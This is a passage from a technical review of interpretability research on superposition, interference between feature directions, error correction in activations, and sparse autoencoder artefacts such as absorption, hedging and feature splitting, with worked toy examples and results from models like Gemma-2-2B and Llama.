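Better readout directions reduce the error but do not eliminate it. If the features in this example are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², a tied readout without a ReLU has a total squared error of at least 90,000σ². The best possible linear readout has an error of 9,000σ², compared with 10,000σ² for always guessing the average. However, the readout errors include tiny false readings on thousands of inactive features, so a threshold may still separate the active features from the inactive ones.

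### Three directions in a plane

The smallest example with more than one dimension has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. Each pair of directions has a dot product of −1/2, which is as little overlap as the Welch bound allows. The table gives the tied readings when every active feature has a value of 1.

| Active features | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
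|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, whatever its value. Two equally active features each appear at half strength. Three equally active features cancel, so the activation is the same as for an input with no active features.

With two active features, the decoder causes the loss of signal. If at most two features can be active, every point in the plane corresponds to exactly one combination of values, so a better decoder could recover both. With three active features, the activation doesn't contain enough information to recover the values. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red, with intensities of 1/3, 0 and 0, has the same activation as a salmon colour with intensities of 1, 2/3 and 2/3, so no decoder can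 distinguish them.

### How many features can be active at once

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) bounds how wide a layer must be for linear readouts to handle k active features at once. The bounds apply when a single set of readout directions must recover each of n features to within a fixed error, on every input with at most k active features. The required width is at most of order k² log n and at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k).

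The upper limit comes from choosing feature directions at random. Once the width is of order k² log n/ε², every overlap is below ε/k, so k active features add less than ε to any reading. For the lower limit, Garg and colleagues proved that in a much narrower layer, some readout must respond by more than ε/k to at least 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so an input with those k features active shifts the reading by more than ε. The proof allows the readout directions to differ from the feature directions.

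Sparse optimisation needs much less width than a linear readout. From all the lists of feature values that could have produced the activation, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Mathematicians working on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, proved that this method can exactly recover every input with k of n features active at a width of order k log(n/k). Ignoring logarithms, ten times as many active features require ten times the width with sparse optimisation and a hundred times with a linear readout.

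The linear result matters because a neuron reads the previous layer through a single dot product, followed by a bias and an activation function. Garg and colleagues proved that adding a bias and an increasing activation function does not improve the growth rate for binary features. A ReLU can make errors rarer, as in the toy model, but it cannot guarantee correct readings on every combination of features in a much narrower layer. Several layers together could do better. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a proof that transformers can carry out an iterative form of sparse recovery.

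The squared growth also comes from requiring success on every input. If overlaps are about 1/√m and all have the worst possible sign, k active features add about k/√m to a reading. If the signs are random, the overlaps mostly cancel and add about √(k/m). Keeping this typical interference small takes a width proportional to k. Vompa proved that for random directions and any fixed set of k active features, a width of order k log n is enough with high probability. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap with a decoder that handles about m/log n active features on typical inputs, but only about √m on the worst ones.

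The difference is large. Suppose that 20 of a million features are active, each with a value of 1, and that every reading must be within 0.5 of the true value. Vompa's formula gives about 3,100 dimensions for a 99% chance of success on a given set of features. The construction by Garg and colleagues, which covers every set of 20, needs about 103,000. A network of realistic width could therefore read its features correctly on nearly all inputs and still fail on some combinations, as we would expect if overlap is a source of error.

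### Why noise makes overlap worse

Overlap can do harm even when a linear readout can remove all the interference. For two features in a plane, a readout perpendicular to feature 2's direction removes all interference from feature 2, but it picks up little of feature 1 when the angle θ between the two feature directions is small. To give the correct value for feature 1, the readout vector needs a length of 1/sin θ, which multiplies any noise in the activation by the same factor. This factor is 1.15 at 60 degrees and 5.8 at 10 degrees.

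Noise here is the remainder r in the earlier formula for a reading, and it includes rounding errors. Garg and colleagues showed that even nearly parallel feature directions can allow accurate linear readouts if the vectors can be long. If the feature and readout vectors must both have lengths close to 1, accurate readouts require nearly orthogonal feature directions. Small overlaps therefore help a network with limited numerical range and some noise.

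Noise also means that less interference is enough to cause an error. Vompa describes the two as sharing one error budget, because the variances of independent errors add. Suppose an inactive feature counts as active when its reading exceeds 0.5, and interference follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. Interference alone then causes a false detection about once in 3.5 million readings, as would independent noise of the same size. Together they cause one about every 5,000 readings.

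### Overlap and scaling laws

If interference causes errors, wider models should make fewer of them. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses this idea to explain part of the neural scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss falls predictably as the model grows. In a network of width m, the average squared overlap of many well-spread directions is about 1/m. If the network's error comes mainly from interference, its loss should therefore be proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width should halve the loss.

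Liu and colleagues tested this in a version of the toy model where some features are more common than others. They controlled superposition through weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, or its opposite, which keeps the directions close to length 1. With weak superposition, the loss came mostly from features that the network had dropped, and how it fell with width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the loss was close to proportional to 1/m for a wide range of frequencies, but it fell faster when frequencies dropped very steeply from common to rare features.

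They then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In the output head, the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each token, the average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/m. They found that the part of the loss that depends on size was proportional to 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred a power of 0.88 ± 0.06 for DeepMind's Chinchilla models from published results.

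These values are close to the predicted 1, but they are weak evidence that interference causes the loss. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and measured overlap only in the output head, so they have no direct evidence about features in the middle layers. Their toy model has no transformer layers, and they did not solve it mathematically. Real models also get deeper as they get wider, which could also lower the loss. A stronger test would be to change the overlap or the feature frequencies and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

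In the same study, networks with stronger superposition had a lower loss than others of the same width, and Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition to improve small models. Interference is a cost compared with a wider network that has room for the same features, but removing it by dropping features would usually make the network worse.

### What the view predicts

The view makes predictions about three kinds of failure, the first of which is adversarial examples. In a network without superposition, the reading of feature 1 is a sum of the true feature values with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so it depends only on feature 1. With superposition, Elhage and colleagues write the weights as roughly (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so an attacker can shift the reading by changing many other features slightly, each in the right direction. In the example with 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, the squares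 of these small weights add up to about 9. A change spread over the other features can therefore move the unfiltered reading about three times as far as a change of the same total size to feature 1 alone.

Attacks should then become easier as the number of features per dimension grows, as they did in the toy model. Training a network to resist attacks should make it represent fewer features and perform worse on ordinary inputs. Attacks should also transfer between models if correlations in the data lead the models to arrange their features in similar ways. Elhage and colleagues, who make these predictions, are unsure how much of this applies in practice, since other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition.

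For ordinary inputs, the view predicts more errors when a task combines many features, particularly features that rarely occur together. Interference between such features adds little to the training loss, so training does little to reduce it. In the toy model, features that never occur together tend to be placed in opposite directions, so they cancel if both are present. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", which a model has to represent without the features that usually accompany Christmas, such as December.

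If features overlap, steering one should also change the readings of others. Adding a times feature i's direction wᵢ to an activation changes the reading of feature j by a(vⱼ·wᵢ), where vⱼ is feature j's readout direction, so the side effect should grow with both steering strength and overlap. If later layers filter small interference as the toy model does, weak steering may change only its target, and side effects on inactive features should appear once the interference exceeds the bias.

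## The view that overlap is organised and partly corrected

Interference does harm only when it makes a reading less accurate. If it makes some readings more accurate, as Prieto and colleagues argue, and later layers cancel much of the remaining interference, a network could have heavily overlapping features and still make few errors.

### How interference can help

Suppose that the words "December" and "Christmas" are two features sharing one dimension. The toy model with independent features would store them in opposite directions, and its ReLU decoder would miss both whenever they appear together. A network could instead store them in the same direction, each with a length of 0.71. A tied readout then gives the same estimate for both words:

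0.71 × 0.71(f₁ + f₂) = ½(f₁ + f₂)

If both words are present, each estimate is correctly 1, and half of it comes from interference. If only one is present, both estimates are ½. The average total squared errors are:

- 2 × P(both words present) for opposite directions
- ½ × P(exactly one word present) for the same direction.

Suppose two words each appear in 5% of texts. If they appear independently, the error is 0.005 when they are represented in opposite directions and 0.0475 when they share a direction. If 3% of texts contain both words, the error is 0.06 for opposite directions and 0.02 for a shared direction, so sharing a direction is better.

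With more dimensions, correlated features can overlap and remain distinguishable. The best linear autoencoder with m dimensions projects the data onto the m directions along which they vary most, which are the directions that principal component analysis finds. If the data vary along only m directions, it recovers every feature perfectly. The interference on feature i is then whatever its own signal does not supply:

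interference = fᵢ − ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ

where fᵢ is the feature's deviation from its average. A feature whose direction has a squared length of 0.1 gets 10% of its reading from its own signal and 90% from other features. Prieto and colleagues call interference of this kind constructive. With independent features, by contrast, the other features carry no information about feature i, so their interference is only noise.

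Real text varies along too many directions for perfect recovery, so some harmful interference remains. A ReLU with a negative bias can filter much of it out, so a network can combine the two mechanisms.

### The bag-of-words experiments

To study features with realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. For each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, they recorded which of these words appeared as a list of 10,000 ones and zeros. They trained the ReLU autoencoder from the 2022 toy model to compress and recover these lists. Each word is a feature, so the researchers knew every feature and its direction.

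In an autoencoder with 200 dimensions, words on similar subjects had similar directions and formed clusters, such as one for sports and one for the sciences. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but they reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. Filtering out interference requires each stored feature to have a direction with a squared length of about 1, so the total squared length for 10,000 words would be about 10,000. Projecting the data onto 800 dimensions gives a total of only 800. Weight decay penalises this total, so it favours constructive overlap, especially when features greatly outnumber dimensions.

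In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a ReLU autoencoder on data with 12 features, correlated like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions in its bottleneck, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, as if they were independent, and with 12 it placed them at right angles. Constructive overlap in this experiment therefore required both correlated data and a small bottleneck.

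Constructive interference had a large effect on some words. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the autoencoder barely recovered it. In real texts, its R² was above 0.5, because words such as the band members' surnames added to its reading. Other words improved the reading in 81% of the test samples containing "Beatles". "Christmas" had a reading of only 0.2 on its own, and words such as "December" contributed much of the rest.

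Filtering was still more common than purely linear recovery. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5. Another 4,073 words reached this level only with a non-linear decoder, and the remaining 5,400 or so presumably did not reach it with either decoder. Even words with an R² below 0.3 formed meaningful clusters, so a meaningful arrangement of directions does not show that a network stores the features accurately.

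### Why months form a circle

The months also formed a circle in an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions trained on the Wikipedia data, and a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived such circles mathematically for word embeddings:

1. The dot product of two words' embeddings approximates how much more often the words appear together than chance would predict.
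2. For two months, this depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. In a 12 × 12 table of these values, each row is therefore the row above it shifted by one place.
3. The eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves. The pair with the largest eigenvalues completes one cycle per year, so plotting the months along these two axes gives a circle.

Other pairs complete two or more cycles and add smaller ripples to the circle. In a sample of 17 million words from Wikipedia, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) found eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59 for the one-cycle pair, and 0.88 and 0.76 for the two-cycle pair.

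Karkada and colleagues then deleted all co-occurrences between months from the statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the correct order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and how often they occur with each month indicates its place in the year. The overlap between two features can therefore depend on how often each occurs with many other features, as well as on how often the two occur together.

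### One circular feature or many correlated ones?

Researchers disagree about whether each of these circles is a single feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that the days of the week form a single two-dimensional feature. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Prieto and colleagues reply that a network could produce the same circle by compressing one-dimensional features, one for each day or month.

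Whether the days of the week are seven features or values of one feature affects any score that compares directions. Neighbouring days on an evenly spaced circle have a cosine similarity of 0.62, which is substantial overlap between seven features but only describes how a single feature is represented.

Engels and colleagues found circles by grouping sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation at the day's name to another day's place on the circle and replaced the part of the activation outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The models evidently use the plane, but seven compressed features lying in the same plane could give the same result.

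Researchers have also tested whether points between the days are meaningful. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday, and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve through the average activations for the seven days at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. As they moved activations along the curve, the model's answer changed smoothly from each day to the next. Moving activations in a straight line instead made the answer jump between days that are not neighbours.

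Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, challenge the idea of a continuous circle. When they steered the same model at layer 2, its output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. They attribute the smooth changes at layer 28 to that layer's closeness to the output. Clock times moved activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as far as clock times did. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

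These results suggest that the model represents seven separate days rather than continuous time. They do not settle whether the days are one feature or seven, because Engels and colleagues' definition does not require continuity. The days of the week are also discrete in reality, so a continuous property such as colour might give a different result.

The circle also seems to have a limited role in calculation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the part of the activation that held the result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model usually output the sum, sometimes with an extra 100. The model computed the sum at layer 18, but a circle for the answer appeared only at layers 22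 to 25.

Some circles come from the network's calculation rather than from correlated features. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113 on data in which no numbers were correlated. It still arranged the numbers in circles, because it used their sines and cosines to compute the answer. To explain a circle, researchers therefore need to check both the correlations in the data and the network's calculation.

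### Activation plateaus

Constructive overlap reduces the harm from interference, and later layers may remove some of what remains. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions without changing their length. The model's output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, and this region of little change is called an activation plateau. There was no such plateau around random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

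Error correction could explain this. A random change adds a little to the readings of many features, as interference does, and later layers may ignore readings below some threshold. A change along one feature's direction concentrates its effect on that feature, so a smaller change should be enough to cross the threshold. An early experiment seemed to confirm this prediction, but Heimersheim later became less confident in the result because of a problem with the baseline.

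Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, designed a more specific test. If correction protects features, the model should respond more strongly to a change along one feature direction than to an equally large change split between two. Their main experiment, on Gemma-2-9B, had four steps:

1. They recorded the activation a at the last token of a short text, at layer 2.
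2. They rotated it by an angle α towards a direction d while keeping its length constant. If d has length 1 and is at right angles to a, the new activation is a cos α + ‖a‖d sin α.
3. They ran the rest of the model and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer had moved. The plateau breaks at the smallest angle where the median movement over 30 texts exceeds a threshold.
4. They repeated this for two directions separately and for mixtures of them.

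Let x be the size of the change along the first direction, as a fraction of the change that breaks the plateau on its own, and let y be the same for the second direction. The researchers fitted the points where mixtures broke the plateau to the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

With p = 2, the curve is a circle, so an even mixture breaks the plateau at the same total size as either direction alone. With a higher p, the mixture must be larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). This factor is 1.05 for p = 2.3 and 1.12 for p = 3, and it approaches 1.41 as p grows.

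With an exponent of 2, the model cannot respond more strongly to every feature than to mixtures of features. The response then depends on a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent directions as the activation space has dimensions. If the model is equally sensitive to all these directions, it responds equally to every direction in the space. Otherwise, some mixtures of the features it is most sensitive to produce a larger response than the feature it is least sensitive to. An exponent above 2 removes this restriction.

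| Directions tested | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in means for concepts such as gender, or for languages | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active sparse autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Average differences between random pairs of activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
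| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The exponents for differences in means also exceeded 2 in five other models. When the researchers rotated these directions towards random ones, the exponent p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. In a toy model with known features, the true feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them gave 2.3 to 2.6. If the candidate directions in language models are only roughly correct, the true exponent could therefore be higher than the measured one.

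The measured effect is small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two directions has to be only 5% larger than a single direction to break the plateau. The effect could matter more for interference spread over many features. If the same formula held for 1,000 directions at right angles, an even mixture would have to be about 1.6 times as large. But the researchers tested only pairs. For differences in means, they used only pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.1, so the results provide little evidence about features that overlap heavily.

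Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim concluded that features probably always have exponents above 2, but that a direction with such an exponent need not be a feature. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also acknowledged that plateaus might have another cause, such as a general tendency of the network to return unusual activations to the region where normal ones lie.

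Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found signs that language models partly correct errors in their activations. They inserted synthetic activations into language models and tracked how fast their lengths grew from layer to layer. The growth was abnormal at first but gradually approached that of natural activations. Natural activations also lay in separate basins, regions where the layers compress differences between nearby points. Between the basins were barriers, where the layers stretch those differences.

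### When correction fails

These findings are all consistent with overlap causing errors on unusual inputs. Constructive interference depends on the correlations in the training data, and Prieto and colleagues note that it will align less well with the signal when the correlations in new data differ. Their autoencoder gave "Christmas" a weaker reading in unusual contexts because the related words were missing and the negative bias that prevented false detections also lowered the reading. A rare combination of features can therefore cause errors even if the network handles each feature well in its usual context.

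Deliberate changes can also overcome correction. If small changes spread over many features have little effect on a model, an attacker can concentrate the change on one feature instead. Finlayson and colleagues found separate basins for refusing and complying in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Moving the activation at the first token of a reply into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. Activations at later tokens, which the researchers had not steered, then tended to stay in the refusal basin. Correction may therefore protect a model from small errors but help preserve large ones.

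### What the two views predict

If overlap is mainly harmful, errors should increase with the total interference from active features, whether or not those features usually occur together. If overlap is organised, errors should depend more on how much a combination of features differs from those in the training data. Researchers could test this by comparing pairs of features that often occur together with pairs that rarely do but overlap equally. The features in both groups would need to be equally common, because networks also handle rare features worse for other reasons.

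The views also differ on what would happen if someone removed the overlap between correlated features without lengthening their directions or retraining the decoder. On the cost view, the readings should become more accurate. On the organised view, they should become less accurate in ordinary texts, because context would no longer support the readings for words such as "Beatles". They should improve mainly in texts where related words create false readings.

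Activation plateaus are consistent with both views, because under either one a network can filter out small interference. The views differ on how much harmful interference remains after this filtering on ordinary inputs. Measuring that requires tracing the effects of overlap to the model's output, since the angles between directions at one layer do not show what later layers will remove.

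## The view that much apparent entanglement comes from the method

The third view attributes much of the measured overlap to researchers' methods, whereas the first two treat it as a property of the network. Researchers may inspect neurons one at a time, or estimate features with a tool that mixes features the network keeps separate. Several studies test for estimation error by using artificial features at exact right angles, so that any overlap between the estimated directions must come from the estimation. Some of the remaining entanglement may be an unnecessary accident of training.

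### Neurons that seem to respond to several things

The simplest case is the pair of features rotated by 45 degrees, where both neurons look polysemantic even though the feature directions do not overlap. How researchers sort inputs can also mislead them. Inputs that seem to express different concepts may share a word, a problem that *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines in individual MLP neurons. Suppose a neuron responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money. Someone who sorted the inputs by meaning would call the neuron polysemantic, but it may only detect the word.

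### Incidental polysemanticity

A neuron can also end up with several features by chance, even if the layer has enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), call this incidental polysemanticity. A forum post, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains it with a variant of the 2022 toy model that has n features and at least as many neurons. Each training input has one active feature with a value of 1. The decoder is tied, with a ReLU and no biases, and training minimises

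Σᵢ [(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁]

where the inner sum runs over every feature j other than i, and ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of wᵢ's coordinates, one per neuron. The first term keeps each direction's length near 1. The second penalises positive interference, and the third penalises neuron activity.

The first term makes each coordinate grow in proportion to its size, while the third shrinks all coordinates by the same amount. Large coordinates therefore grow and small ones fall to zero. By the end of training, each feature is usually represented by the single neuron most aligned with its random starting direction.

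With m neurons, two given features have the same best neuron with probability 1/m. If their coordinates on it have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one feature usually loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference and both features can stay. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/(4m)

For 256 features, this gives about 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256, and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range roughly matched the formula. Removing incidental polysemanticity by widening the layer would take about n² neurons, although n neurons are enough to give every feature its own.

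This undermines the inference that a network with polysemantic neurons has too few neurons for its features. But the entanglement is real, because the two features on a shared neuron point in opposite directions (cosine similarity −1). The result also depends on training inputs that never have more than one active feature. A commenter on the post predicted that most of the sharing would disappear if features were often active together. The post's lead writer agreed that the assumption matters, but considered it fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together. Nobody in the discussion claimed to know how much polysemanticity in real networks is incidental.

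### How absorption mixes features that do not overlap

Sparse autoencoders avoid the neuron basis, but their training objective can mix features too. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved this for two features in a hierarchy. Let feature 1 be "starts with S" and feature 2 be "is the word 'short'", so that feature 2 is active only when feature 1 is. Their directions w₁ and w₂ have length 1 and are at right angles, and each feature has the value 1 when active. Now consider an SAE with two latents and no constants, where δ is a number from 0 to 1:

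| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w₁ − δw₂ | w₁ |
| 2 | w₂ | w₂ + δw₁ |

At δ = 0, each latent matches one feature. A higher δ moves more of feature 1's contribution into latent 2. Only two kinds of non-zero activation can occur:

1. If only feature 1 is active, the activation is w₁. Latent 1 has the value 1 and latent 2 has the value 0, so the reconstruction is w₁.
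2. If both are active, the activation is w₁ + w₂. Latent 1 has the value 1 − δ and latent 2 has the value 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂.

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so only the sparsity term can distinguish between these solutions. Leaving out the factor λ, the average penalty is

P(both active) × (2 − δ) + P(only feature 1 active)

If both features are active on 20% of inputs and feature 1 alone on 30%, the penalty is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 = 0.7 without absorption. With full absorption (δ = 1), it falls to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Latent 1 then stays off whenever the word is "short".

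In this calculation, latent 2's decoder direction has a length of √2 at δ = 1. Many SAEs require a length of 1, which would raise the latent's value to 1.41. The penalty would then be 0.58, which is still lower than it would be without absorption.

The two decoder directions now have a cosine similarity of 0.71, although the features' own directions have a similarity of 0. Absorption also distorts the activity of the latents. Feature 2 never occurs without feature 1, but the two latents are never active together. An entanglement score based on directions would therefore be too high, and one based on joint activity would be too low.

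Chanin and colleagues also trained an SAE with four latents on four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature (the specific one) could occur only with another (the general one), the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific feature's latent, but it still recovered the other two features, which remained independent. Absorption was weaker when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

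### The first-letter test in Gemma-2-2B

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by asking Google's Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words, in prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T". They trained a linear probe for each letter and compared these probes with the latents of the public Gemma Scope SAEs. No SAE's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did.

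In one layer 3 SAE, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", although the probe for S classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 was on other words. It therefore added a similar amount along the probe's direction.

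The researchers then switched off each active latent in turn and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the part of its decoder direction that lay along the probe, switching it off had no significant effect. The model therefore seems to use the same "starts with S" direction to spell "short" as it does for other words, even though the SAE assigns that direction to a different latent.

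To measure absorption more broadly, they looked for words that a probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for the letter. They counted such a word as a case of absorption if one other latent was at least slightly aligned with the probe and affected the spelling much more than any other latent did. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. It appeared in every SAE they tested, including some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

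This count probably understates the problem because it omits cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is only weakly active. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has moved the information to another position. Spelling is an unusually clear hierarchy, since every word has exactly one first letter, so the rates may differ for other kinds of feature.

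### Dictionaries that are too narrow or too wide

If an SAE has fewer latents in its dictionary (its set of learned directions) than the network has features, it can reduce its reconstruction error by merging features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging.

In their simplest example, an SAE has one latent for two orthogonal features. Feature 1 alone is active on 20% of inputs, both are active on 5%, and feature 2 never occurs alone. Suppose that the latent reads and writes along a single direction, at an angle θ from w₁ towards w₂. The squared error is sin²θ when only feature 1 is active and 1 − sin 2θ when both are, so the average error is

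0.2 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ)

A latent that exactly matches feature 1 has θ = 0 and an error of 0.05. The error reaches its minimum of 0.038 at about 13 degrees. At that angle, the latent contains 0.24 times as much of w₂ as of w₁, close to the ratio of about a quarter in the SAE that the researchers trained. When they made feature 2 less likely when feature 1 was present, the latent contained a negative amount of w₂ instead.

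Hedging should shrink when an SAE gets more latents, because a merged feature can then move to a latent of its own. The researchers used this to detect hedging in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones. They compared this with continued training without new latents, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. Hedging fell sharply as the width rose from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never reached zero. In one case, an older latent for the HTML attribute that links to style sheets lost a component to a new latent for style sheets.

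Widening a dictionary also causes feature splitting, in which one feature of the network is split across several more specific latents. One Gemma Scope SAE had separate latents for words starting with "L" and with "l", although a single probe could find both. *A is for Absorption* treats such a split as mostly harmless, because both latents are still easy to recognise. But it can distort a measure of entanglement, since the latents may have similar directions and look like two overlapping features.

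| Fault | What happens to the latents | Main cause | Worse when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | One latent mixes several features | Reconstruction error | The dictionary is narrow |
| Absorption | A general latent stays off where a specific one takes its place | Sparsity | The dictionary is wide |
| Splitting | Several latents divide one feature | Extra latents and sparsity | The dictionary is wide |

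No SAE width avoids splitting, absorption and hedging all at once. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents, showed less absorption and splitting on the first-letter task in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). But their smaller groups are in effect narrow SAEs, so Chanin and colleagues expect more hedging. Giving the smaller groups less weight in training improved several test scores but did not eliminate absorption or hedging.

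It is unclear which statistic of the data best predicts the mixing. Chanin and colleagues attribute the mixing to correlation, whereas Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that it depends on how often features occur together. In their model, features are orthogonal and either present or absent, and a latent stands for one feature or a whole group. Suppose that an SAE has two latents for three independent features, each present on 60% of inputs. Giving two features their own latents and dropping the third causes an average error of 0.6. Merging two of them causes an error only when exactly one of the pair is present, which happens 48% of the time, so merging is better even though the features are uncorrelated. This matters most for very common features, because sparse independent features rarely occur together.

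Mencattini and colleagues also proved that, with the same number of active latents, an SAE restricted to unmixed latents can never be more accurate than one whose latents may mix features. If the best SAE mixes features, removing the mixing must reduce either accuracy or sparsity. The exact reductions they derive depend on the simplified model.

### The wrong number of active latents

Even an SAE of the right width mixes features if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data in *Sparse but Wrong* from 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active features per input. An SAE with 11 active latents per input recovered all the features. With 18, some latents were mixtures but many were correct. With 5, every latent was a mixture, containing positive amounts of features that tended to occur with its main feature and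 negative amounts of features that tended not to.

With five active latents, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true feature directions. Anyone choosing between the two by reconstruction and sparsity, the usual measure of quality, would therefore have rejected the correct SAE.

In the toy model, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions was lowest at the correct number of active latents. The researchers then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The similarity rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active, and the SAEs also did best on probing tasks near that number. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100 active latents. The measured overlap between latents can therefore depend heavily on the number of active latents set in training, even when the language model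 is the same.

The figure of 200 is only a rough guide. One of the Gemma curves is nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out numbers that are too low. On the first-letter task, Gemma Scope latents were cleanest with 25 to 100 active latents. The best number may also differ between latents in the same SAE, so one setting could be too low for some and too high for others.

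### What changes between training runs

SAEs start from random weights, set by a number called the seed. Shi and colleagues and Barez and colleagues both list instability between seeds as a known problem of SAEs. If two runs on the same activations produce different latents, at most one set can match the network's features exactly.

Two runs can find different directions that span the same subspace. Suppose one run finds w₁ and w₂, and another finds w₁ and (w₁ + w₂)/√2. Comparing latents one by one would give one match and one pair with a cosine similarity of only 0.71. But both pairs span the same plane, and either can reconstruct any activation in it. Good reconstruction requires the latents to span the subspace in which the activations vary, but it constrains their individual directions much less. This suggests that a small group of latents, such as those for the days of the week, could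 be more stable across runs as a group than individually. The groups compared have to be small because all the latents of a wide SAE together usually span the entire activation space.

Theoretical results give only limited reason to trust the individual directions an SAE finds. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that one SAE variant recovers the true features under certain assumptions about the activations. They also cite Cui and colleagues, who found that in the cases they analysed, the best possible SAE recovers the true features only under strict conditions on sparsity.

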